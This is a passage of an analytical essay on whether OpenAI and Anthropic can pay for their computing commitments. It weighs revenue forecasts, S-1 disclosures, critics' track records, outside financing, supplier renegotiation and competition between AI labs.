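The Journal's April report also contained the most direct warning from inside OpenAI. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had reportedly told colleagues that without faster revenue growth the company might be unable to "pay for future computing contracts" (quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Growth Miss Rattles AI Chip and Cloud Stocks*, 2026). Board members were reportedly examining data-centre deals more closely. OpenAI had also missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, reaching 900 million in February.

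OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait" and said the business was "firing on all cylinders". Friar and Sam Altman said they were "totally aligned" and that claims to the contrary were "ridiculous". The Next Web notes that these replies don't address the specific claims. OpenAI and the two executives denied a disagreement between them and disputed the general impression of weakness, but Friar could have given the warning and still agreed with Altman about what to do.

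Her reported warning is conditional, and raising such risks is part of a finance chief's job. It shows that someone with access to the real payment schedule thought the risk worth discussing, but not how likely she thought it was. OpenAI didn't scale back its plans afterwards, and the presentation it prepared in July projected far more spending than its February target.

Anthropic gave a similar warning publicly in its S-1. It wrote that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments, but also that "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Kahn quotes both sentences, which together come close to the critics' argument. They confirm that Anthropic's present revenue isn't enough to meet its commitments and that paying on schedule depends on growth. They aren't a forecast of failure, because companies fill the risk section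 of an S-1 with everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Critics most often quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute. Its annualised revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold each year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. A company that trusted the forecast could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could stop such a company from going bankrupt. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be $250 billion, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion.

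The same arithmetic applies to smaller orders, and a delay hurts a company more the faster it expected to grow. Suppose a company orders compute worth half its expected revenue for the year, but its growth arrives a year late and revenue stays flat. If it expected revenue to triple, the bill is one and a half times its revenue. If it expected 30% growth, the bill is 65% of its revenue.

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reported the remarks under a headline about the risk of bankruptcy if forecasts are off by a year. Zitron quoted them in May and concluded that if Amodei "mistimes growth his company explodes". But Amodei was describing a purchase he had decided against, and Zitron left out a sentence from the same answer: "Things would have to go pretty badly for us to be in financial trouble."

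That reassurance is now dated, because Anthropic took on most of its commitments during 2026. Its compute bill is still far below $1 trillion a year. From late 2027, the bill averages about 60% of the $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue that Rolfes cites as Anthropic's projection for 2028. If revenue fell 20% short of that projection, the shortfall that bankrupts the company in Amodei's example, it would still exceed the compute bill, before salaries and other costs.

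Amodei was harsher about his competitors. He said some seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were signing huge deals because it sounded cool. He didn't name them, and he has an interest in making rivals look reckless.

### Who thinks bankruptcy is likely

Friar's reported warning, Amodei's example and Anthropic's S-1 all support the claim that a company could run out of money if its growth fell well short of plan. Gradient Flow makes the same claim about compute contracts in general but doesn't expect a sudden default. A company that can't afford its minimum payments can raise more money, renegotiate or sublet capacity, and Gradient Flow thinks investors should watch for quiet changes to contract terms. JRT Studio is also undecided, but describes a case in which subletting fails because OpenAI can't pay for its compute and Anthropic doesn't want it.

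Zitron accepts the conditional claim but goes further, arguing that failure is likely because the condition is already coming true. In May he wrote that both companies were slowing down when they needed to speed up, and that OpenAI's growth "appears to be collapsing". In November, *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) still directed readers to his argument that OpenAI "will eventually kill Oracle".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in August 2026, "I still expect the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later." He said unpaid bills or a loss of confidence could cause the collapse, and that he had mostly focused on confidence. He was predicting the collapse of the AI boom as a whole, and didn't say when either company would fail.

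*After the AI Crash* makes an industry-wide case too. It cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that AI companies need $650 billion of annual revenue to justify $5 trillion of planned construction, and Bain's estimate that they need $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $17 billion in 2025. These figures suggest that somebody will lose money on data centres, though not necessarily the AI companies. Too many data centres would make computing power cheaper, which would help buyers that hadn't already fixed their prices, but OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed much of theirs.

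### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Zitron's April 2025 essay on OpenAI is old enough to check, and so are some of his claims from May 2026.

| Date | Zitron's forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI could spend $28bn or more in 2025 | Its costs were about $34bn |
| April 2025 | It was unclear how OpenAI could reach its 2025 revenue target of $12.7bn | Its revenue was about $13bn |
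| April 2025 | OpenAI needed at least $40bn a year and was unlikely to keep raising it; nobody but SoftBank was willing to pay | It raised $122bn in March 2026, including up to $50bn from Amazon and $30bn from Nvidia |
| May 2026 | Anthropic "has no way to keep growing" | Its third-quarter revenue was about 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's growth "appears to be collapsing" | Its annualised revenue rose from about $25bn in April to about $40bn later in the year |

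Zitron was right about the costs and, if anything, underestimated them. He was also right that OpenAI would need enormous outside funding. According to Where's Your Ed At's *The OpenAI Bubble*, OpenAI could pay for its 2026 compute only because of its March funding round, from which it had received at least $50 billion by midyear.

He was wrong about revenue and investors, the two things that decide whether a company with high costs survives. He disputes the revenue figures. In November 2025 he reported, citing people at Microsoft's cloud business, that OpenAI's sales for the first three quarters were billions of dollars lower than others had reported, and he thinks OpenAI is probably overstating them. Even if he is right, investors did provide the money. His point about who would provide it has held up a little better, since Amazon and Nvidia both sell computing power or chips and expect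 to get some of their investment back as sales.

Two wrong forecasts about investors don't prove that OpenAI and Anthropic will always be able to raise money. Both companies were still growing quickly when they raised it, so the record is evidence against Zitron's judgement that a slowdown was close, but much weaker evidence about what a real slowdown would do. Marcus has given no date, so nobody can check his forecast yet. Groundbreaker does give one, forecasting that OpenAI's cash would turn negative in the first quarter of 2027 without new capital. If OpenAI raises more money before then, that forecast will go untested too.

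## The case that the commitments can be met

The critics' forecasts about revenue and investors have been wrong so far, but that doesn't show how the companies will pay. Defenders make four main replies, each against a different premise of the insolvency argument.

| Reply | Premise it denies | How the company gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue will outgrow the payments | Growth will slow enough to matter | It pays from sales |
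| Computing costs will fall relative to revenue | Sales will go on falling short of costs | It pays from sales, because each dollar of compute earns more |
| Investors and lenders will fund the gap | They will pull back when growth slows | It pays with outside money until sales catch up |
| Suppliers will renegotiate before they let a customer fail | Suppliers will insist on full payment | It pays less than it promised, or pays later |

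Someone who expects suppliers to renegotiate can accept that growth will slow, that sales won't cover the bills and that investors will leave, and still think OpenAI and Anthropic will avoid bankruptcy. The original commitments wouldn't be met in that case, because the suppliers would have agreed to change them and would bear part of the cost.

### Altman's answer for OpenAI

OpenAI gave its best-known answer in November 2025, a day after Sarah Friar told a conference that the company was exploring federal loan guarantees, which would attract more lenders and make borrowing cheaper (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Explores US Loan Guarantees to Fund $1 Trillion AI Infrastructure Push*). Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that the only guarantees it had discussed were for American chip factories (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI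 Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025).

He then explained how OpenAI would pay for about $1.4 trillion of planned spending over eight years. It expected to end 2025 with an annual revenue run rate above $20 billion and, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025), to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. According to the technology news site CIOL (2025), he expected revenue from business customers, consumer devices, robotics, scientific discovery and selling computing power to other companies. He added that OpenAI might raise more equity or debt.

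Altman gave no yearly figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the money he expected from sales. If "hundreds of billions" meant $200 billion, the run rate would have to grow by about 58% a year for five years. Revenue from 2026 to 2030 would then add up to roughly $400 billion. Three more years at $200 billion would bring the total to about $1 trillion, which is $400 billion less than the plan would cost, even before paying any staff. So he needed growth to continue well into the 2030s, much higher revenue in 2030, or a lot of outside money.

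Selling spare computing power would protect OpenAI against ordering too much only if other companies were still short of it. If demand for AI fell overall, other companies would be trying to sell their spare capacity too.

OpenAI's later forecasts are more specific. The Next Web reports a target of $280 billion of revenue in 2030. About $100 billion of that would come from advertising, which OpenAI launched in February 2026 and expected to bring in $2.5 billion that year. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports a forecast that total revenue will triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. Revenue would then have to grow about 39% a year to reach the 2030 target. Even if revenue triples, OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, so it also needs money from investors or lenders.

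### How Anthropic decides how much to buy

At a New York Times conference in December 2025, covered in Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Dario Amodei described how Anthropic decides how much compute to buy. He said it had to decide then how much it wanted for 2027 without knowing whether its 2026 revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion, a range he calls the "cone of uncertainty". If Anthropic buys too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it risks bankruptcy. It therefore aims for an amount it is comfortable with "even in the 10th percentile scenario", which seems to mean an amount it could still pay for if revenue were lower than in 90% of its forecasts.

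Amodei said Anthropic's profit margins determine how much room it has for error, and he gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast two months later. In his example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion. It uses the other half to train models and makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand were a third lower than planned, revenue would be $100 billion, just enough to pay for the compute. The company would have more chips for research, but no profit and no money to pay its staff.

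In his account, an AI company makes a profit in years when it underestimated demand and a loss in years when it overestimated it. This differs from the usual picture of a startup that loses money until it is big enough and then becomes profitable for good. It also means that one profitable year is weak evidence that the company will be able to pay its bills two years later.

Amodei thinks Anthropic is safer than companies that sell mainly to consumers because business customers are less fickle. They may be, but many of Anthropic's can leave at short notice.

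His method was too cautious in its first year. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by July 2026, above the top of his range, and the company had to buy expensive short-term compute. But it has since signed most of its commitments, and outsiders can't check whether these pass the same test because Anthropic hasn't published its pessimistic forecast.

At the December conference, Amodei also said that a company could overextend itself by signing so many supplier deals that it needed to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic now projects about that much revenue for 2028. It could fall somewhat short of that and still pay its suppliers, but it is much closer to his example than when he gave it.

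### What growth and falling costs would have to deliver

Amodei finds it hard to imagine that AI won't bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the founder of the chip research firm argues that inference will be a bigger market than oil. These forecasts cover the whole industry, but a company with fixed bills needs its own share of the revenue to arrive on time.

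Anthropic's revenue would have to rise from about $68 billion a year to well above the $117 billion a year that it owes on average from late 2027. The $117 billion is less than double its current revenue, and its first-half revenue grew fourteenfold in a year. But Mowshowitz, who is optimistic about the company, expects it to need more compute than it has ordered. Anthropic can't sell much more AI without more chips, so some of the growth will bring new bills. Growth can cover the commitments only if revenue rises faster than all of the payments, including those in contracts that Anthropic hasn't signed yet.

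The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capacity will rise from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. It sees a path to large revenue growth in 2027, but it takes demand "as a given", and the critics dispute that assumption.

Paying suppliers is easier than satisfying shareholders. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, and Dina now values the company at about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic could miss that revenue by a wide margin and still pay for its compute, though a falling share price would make it harder to raise money to do so.

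Cheaper chips alone won't make the commitments affordable, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already fixed many of the prices they will pay for compute. To meet their existing commitments more easily, they must earn more from the same capacity or use less of it for training.

Patel argues that companies can earn more from the same capacity by designing models, software and chips to suit each other. He thinks many small improvements could multiply into a hundredfold gain. But competition may force companies to pass much of the saving on to customers. A Fortune essay (2026) that argues for betting against AI shares estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are pushing inference prices down by 30% to 50% a year. At those rates, a company must sell between 43% and 100% more output each year to keep its revenue level. To do that, it needs both the efficiency to produce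 the extra output and enough customers to buy it.

Amodei's case depends more on training costs. In another of his examples, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so the model makes $2 billion over its life. The company still loses money that year because it spends $10 billion on the next model. It would break even if the next model cost $3 billion. Amodei expects training costs to level off eventually and the company to become profitable then.

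Research by the group Epoch AI suggests that compute growth will have to slow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, faster than the world's supply of AI chips grew. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that growth at such a pace could raise their share to about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling every year would require the industry to more than double its spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Slower compute growth would hold down training bills, but Epoch AI warns that it could also slow model improvements and revenue growth.

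Anthropic's costs have already fallen relative to its revenue. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later. Anthropic attributes this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. That is good evidence that growth can cover fixed costs, but it doesn't show that costs would keep falling relative to revenue if sales slowed.

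Profit forecasts are unreliable even a few months ahead. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, or a profit of $2.5 billion on its own adjusted measure, so the forecast was much too high by the first measure and much too low by the second.

### Outside money and lenient suppliers

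Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the most detailed independent case that the companies can raise the money. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026 Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the plan, with $34.5 billion for Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

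This is better evidence than a funding round at the height of a boom, since lenders committed the money while the company was still small. Most of the lenders were protected, though, because Broadcom and Google had agreed to cover some of the losses if payments stopped. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, but it expects the labs to finance much larger projects only if they and the market keep growing.

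The funding rebuttal holds only if money would keep coming in a bad year. Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more, but Zinner reports that Google can defer funding linked to revenue targets, so that money would be least certain when Anthropic needed it most. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies and is still trying to close a $20 billion funding round. Outside money also only delays the problem, because interest and new shareholders' claims keep growing until the business can cover its own costs.

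Suppliers may be willing to renegotiate because they would lose a lot if a customer failed. According to Global Data Center Hub, most of the assets Anthropic relies on are on other companies' balance sheets, and those companies borrow against its promise to pay. Oracle is in a similar position with OpenAI. Fortune reports that Oracle has $248 billion of data-centre leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often run for five. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Oracle would still owe the rent, so it might well prefer to accept smaller payments from OpenAI for a while.

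But Oracle would have to pay its landlords in full while collecting less from OpenAI. The renegotiation reply works only if a supplier gains more from a reduced payment than from renting the chips to someone else, and can survive on that payment. When chips are scarce, a supplier can easily find another customer and has little reason to offer a discount. In a slump it has a strong reason to offer one, but its own finances will probably be weaker too. The other suppliers must accept cuts too, and none of them will want to do so if the company is still paying a rival in full.

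### The risk of buying too little

Altman and Amodei both argue that ordering too little compute is dangerous. Altman wrote in his November post that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that a shortage would do more harm. As evidence, he said that OpenAI already had to limit usage and delay new features.

Anthropic makes a similar point in its S-1. Forlini quotes the company as saying its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and reports its worry that cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, may serve their own needs first. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to speed up AI development, and notes that the company expects to lose to rivals if this doesn't work.

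If Anthropic runs short of compute, Rolfes told Morningstar, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. Usage limits are already affecting customers. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of those limits were allowances in the customers' own plans, which may reflect pricing rather than a shortage of chips. Customers who are blocked for a while also don't necessarily leave.

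Buying late is also expensive. Epoch AI found that by May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

A shortage in 2026 doesn't prove that there will be one in 2028, when much of the new capacity opens. Amodei also disputes that a company must match whatever its rivals buy. When his interviewer suggested that a competitor might spend $1 trillion a year, he answered that it would gain something but might go bankrupt first. He added that extra research spending brings diminishing returns, so raising it from $50 billion to $70 billion would improve a model only slightly. If he is right, a company that buys too little compute mainly loses sales to customers it can't serve.

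### Who gains and who pays if the bet fails

A hypothetical example shows why a company might risk bankruptcy to avoid a shortage. In 2026, a lab with no savings must decide how much compute to order for 2028, when demand may be strong or weak. A small order costs $10 billion and a large one $40 billion. The supplier spends the full price of the order on building the capacity, and the lab pays in 2028.

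| Order | Demand | Cash left after other costs | Compute bill | Shareholders get | Supplier loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Strong | $20bn | $10bn | $10bn | $0 |
| Small | Weak | $16bn | $10bn | $6bn | $0 |
| Large | Strong | $70bn | $40bn | $30bn | $0 |
| Large | Weak | $16bn | $40bn | $0 | $24bn |

A lab that places a small compute order can always pay for it, but if demand is strong, it has to turn customers away, and they go to a rival.

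If the chance of strong demand is 80%, the small order gives shareholders an average of $9.2 billion and the large one gives them $24 billion. The supplier loses an average of $4.8 billion on the large order. Subtracting that loss leaves $19.2 billion, more than twice the value of the small order, so the large order is worth the one-in-five chance of bankruptcy in this example.

At a 50% chance of strong demand, the lab's shareholders still do better with the large order, which gives them $15 billion on average instead of $8 billion. But the supplier now loses $12 billion on average, so the two sides together get only $3 billion from the large order. Shareholders ignore that loss because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. They prefer the large order whenever the chance of strong demand is above about 23%, even though the small order is worth more to the two sides together unless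 that chance is above 60%.

A careful supplier would charge for this risk. If strong and weak demand were equally likely, it would need an extra $24 billion when demand was strong to cover its losses when demand was weak. Shareholders would then average only $3 billion from the large order, so they would choose the small one. The lab therefore orders too much only if its supplier underestimates the risk or somebody else agrees to bear it.

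Lenders do charge for the risk in Anthropic's case. Epoch AI reports that investors lent $4.5 billion for Anthropic's Google chips at 8.5% interest, without Broadcom's protection. Most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75%, partly because they also get repaid first. Broadcom takes on much of those lenders' risk in return for selling more chips. The unprotected lenders could lose most of their money if Anthropic fails, and they earn no more than 8.5% however well it does.

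The lab in the example can lose only its future profits. If it had $24 billion in the bank, weak demand would cost its shareholders that money and the supplier would get paid in full, so they would take the whole loss into account. Anthropic is closer to this second case. It already had large reserves in September, and according to Dina it raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November. OpenAI, which expects to burn $45 billion this year, has less of a cushion.

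Some suppliers would also profit if the two companies succeeded. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI. The banks and funds that lend to data-centre developers usually earn only interest.

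## Whether revenue will keep growing

Most of the defenders' case depends on rising sales. That includes the part about outside money, because investors have so far backed OpenAI and Anthropic only while both were growing quickly. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's sales growth sped up after a slower summer, while OpenAI's sales stopped growing.

### Anthropic's slower quarter

The table gives Anthropic's quarterly revenue, with figures from Rijo, Fortune (2026), Cape Fear Advisors and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm. The amounts for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtracting the other quarters from totals for longer periods.

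| Quarter | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $0.20bn | | |
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | $0.18bn | 91% |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | $0.41bn | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $0.60bn | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | $0.66bn | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $2.69bn | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $6.82bn | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $5.40bn | 47% |

The drop in growth from 144% to 47% may not be the start of the slowdown that critics expect, because growth also fell to 48% at the end of 2025 and then nearly tripled. The dollar amounts are a better sign of a slowdown. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the third quarter of 2026 was the first on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before.

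Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but it disappointed some investors. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that some people left a private meeting in October expecting Anthropic to restrain its valuation target.

Mowshowitz mostly blames the models. He writes that people disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and he mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

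The October figures support him. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion higher than a month earlier. It had risen only from about $65 billion to $71 billion between July and the end of September. Anthropic has published no later figure.

A rise from $71 billion to $81 billion is 14% in a month. If Anthropic kept growing at that rate through December, its fourth-quarter revenue would be about $23 billion, 37% more than in the third quarter. Quarterly growth would still slow again in percentage terms, though the dollar increase would be the second largest on record. If sales stayed at October's level, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, an increase of 19%.

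Anthropic warned in the same filing that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). It is hard to tell how sharply from such a short history. On 29 October, Cape Fear Advisors projected Anthropic's 2027 revenue at anywhere from $82 billion to $193 billion or more. The low figure assumes the third-quarter slowdown continues, and the high one uses the slowest of eight growth rates calculated from the S-1. Two days later the run rate had reached $81 billion, so the low figure now amounts to assuming that growth stopped in the autumn.

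Anthropic projects 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Rolfes. To reach that from October's run rate, revenue would have to grow by about 70% a year, much slower than the current pace.

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the marketplace's fee as an expense. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while a company that counts only what it keeps would report $80. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) argues that this inflates Anthropic's figures relative to such companies. The growth rates are still a fair guide as long as marketplaces handle a similar share of sales from quarter to quarter.

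### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion, according to reporting by The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, compared with Anthropic's $4.7 billion. By the third quarter OpenAI was well behind, with revenue that Dina puts at $10 billion. Even so, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew about 50% from the second quarter to the third, slightly more than Anthropic's.

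*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. This was about 20% below the company's own expectations, which implies that it had expected a little over $60 billion.

The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model on 17 November, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), so its reception can't explain why sales failed to grow in October. Competition is a more likely reason. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and on 13 October Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of Astra's price.

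Even with the stall, OpenAI is on track to meet its 2026 revenue forecast of $35 billion. Growth of about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter implies about $6.7 billion in the second, and a run rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion in the fourth. With first-quarter revenue, the total is almost exactly $35 billion.

To reach the forecast of about $105 billion for 2027, OpenAI would have to increase its monthly sales, now about $4.2 billion, by about 11% every month from January to December. It would end the year at a run rate of about $175 billion. Huxiu cites an October report that OpenAI expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. From there, monthly growth of 6% would have been enough. Missing that target by $20 billion would nearly double the required growth rate. OpenAI grew faster than 11% a month during the summer, but it would have to sustain about 11%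 for a whole year.

OpenAI replied to Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it was still "in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential. The doubling came before total sales stalled in October and November. If enterprise sales had kept growing at anything like that rate during the stall, consumer sales would have had to fall for the total to stay flat. OpenAI also didn't say how large its enterprise sales were, so the doubling may have started from a small base. Still, the doubling is good evidence that businesses will quickly spend more with OpenAI when they like its models.

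On 3 December Sarah Friar said that OpenAI's advertising run rate had gone from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. But Huxiu notes that OpenAI calculated the $3 billion from its sales on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year in the United States. Even if every day were that good, advertising would bring in only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, twice as many as in April. But someone on the $20 plan pays the same however much they use ChatGPT, so heavier use raises OpenAI's costs without raising its revenue. Huxiu reports that Greg Brockman has told staff that the number of users will no longer be the company's most important measure before it goes public, and that they should instead give priority to work that brings in revenue soon.

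OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's $81 billion aren't strictly comparable. Landymore writes that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure.

### What customers have promised to spend

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, almost the same share as in the first half. Many of them can cut back at any time. Two figures in Anthropic's S-1, remaining performance obligations and net revenue retention, give some idea of whether they will.

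Remaining performance obligations are the value of signed business that a company still has to deliver. If a customer commits to spending at least $30 million over three years and uses $10 million in the first, $20 million remains. A customer who spends $30 million a year without a commitment adds nothing to the figure. US accounting rules also let companies leave out contracts that last a year or less.

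Anthropic's remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has yet to record, were $10.8 billion at the end of June and, according to Sacra, $13.8 billion at the end of September. They set a low floor for future revenue, since the September figure equals less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate, down from about 12 weeks in June. Anthropic's discounted multi-year contracts haven't kept pace with its sales. Customers can also use what they have bought later than expected, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that their usage affects when Anthropic records the revenue.

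OpenAI has published neither measure, so outsiders have even less to go on.

Net revenue retention is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same customers spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900% on 30 September, so its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

That is far higher than PitchBook's estimate before the S-1 came out, which was 140% with an upper bound of 170%. If the 900% covers all of Anthropic's customers from the third quarter of 2025, they provided about $12 billion of its $17 billion of revenue a year later. Most of the growth would then have come from existing customers spending more, which is better evidence of real demand than growth from new accounts.

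But net revenue retention can be high even when many customers have left. If ten customers each spend $100,000, and a year later nine have left and the tenth spends $9 million, net revenue retention is 900%. It is also slow to reflect spending cuts, because it compares spending with a year ago. A customer that increased its spending twentyfold by June and then halved it would still be spending ten times as much as before.

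PitchBook valued Anthropic's retention partly because it thought contracts keep business customers, while consumers stay out of habit. The S-1 weakens that distinction because many of Anthropic's business customers have no long-term contract. They stay because they find Claude useful or because switching is inconvenient.

### How concentrated the revenue is

Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters report on the draft prospectus cited in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Anthropic didn't name the customers, but some investors had guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both tools let users choose between models from several companies.

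Anthropic depends less on any one customer now. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together provided about 25% over that period and 21% in the third quarter, when they averaged about 4% each. As long as sales grow by 14% a month, Anthropic could replace the revenue from a customer of that size in about ten days. If sales were flat, replacing it would take much longer.

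Most revenue still comes from large customers. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September and provided 74% of revenue. About 250 of them spent more than $10 million each. About 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%.

Spending is uneven within companies as well. According to Huxiu, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The heaviest 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much. A rival with a better coding tool could therefore take a good deal of revenue by winning over fairly few programmers.

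Anthropic also has to keep winning over its existing customers with new models. Cape Fear Advisors reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months to 30 September. Customers switch to new models within months, so a disappointing release could hurt sales almost at once. Fast switching helps Anthropic when a release goes well, as Opus 5.5 apparently did in October.

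A smaller part of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms, and stricter enforcement would presumably remove some of it. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that these customers provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### Competition between the labs

Customers can switch quickly, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies through one account. Huxiu estimates each model's share of spending there. GPT-6 Astra had reached 23.9% about two weeks after its release in September, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9% at the same point after its own release. Claude Opus 5.5 peaked at 33.4% in its fourth week.

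These swings are probably larger than those elsewhere, because OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch easily. A bank that has tested one model and connected it to its own systems will move more slowly. 程 points out that replacing a model entirely has costs, even though many companies want to use more than one. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them after each release. Such a company can spend much less with one of them without cancelling anything.

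The two labs' run rates in October fit this pattern. Anthropic's rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's barely moved. Their combined sales were still growing, which is evidence against Zitron's view that customers are about to reach the limit of what they will spend on AI. But OpenAI can't use Anthropic's revenue to pay Oracle, and Anthropic's growth could also stall, as OpenAI's did in the autumn, if it released a model that customers didn't like.

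Google can hurt both companies' revenue. Forlini reports that Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, has been gaining share on OpenRouter since its release in November. Google also has other profitable businesses to pay for its AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be short-lived, particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for expansion. Google's cloud business sells Claude alongside Gemini, so customers may be able to switch from Claude to Gemini without changing supplier.

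The labs can also lose business by competing with their own customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic wants to sell more of these specialised products, and each one gives some of its customers a reason to leave.

OpenAI has become less selective about its customers. On 2 December it reversed its decision to stop supplying Cursor, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and is called Grok Build. It offered the tool its whole GPT-6 family, although Musk also owns a competing AI lab. Huxiu links the reversal to OpenAI's need for revenue.

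### Open-weight models

Open-weight models push down prices, and large customers can download one and adapt it to replace the model they were buying.

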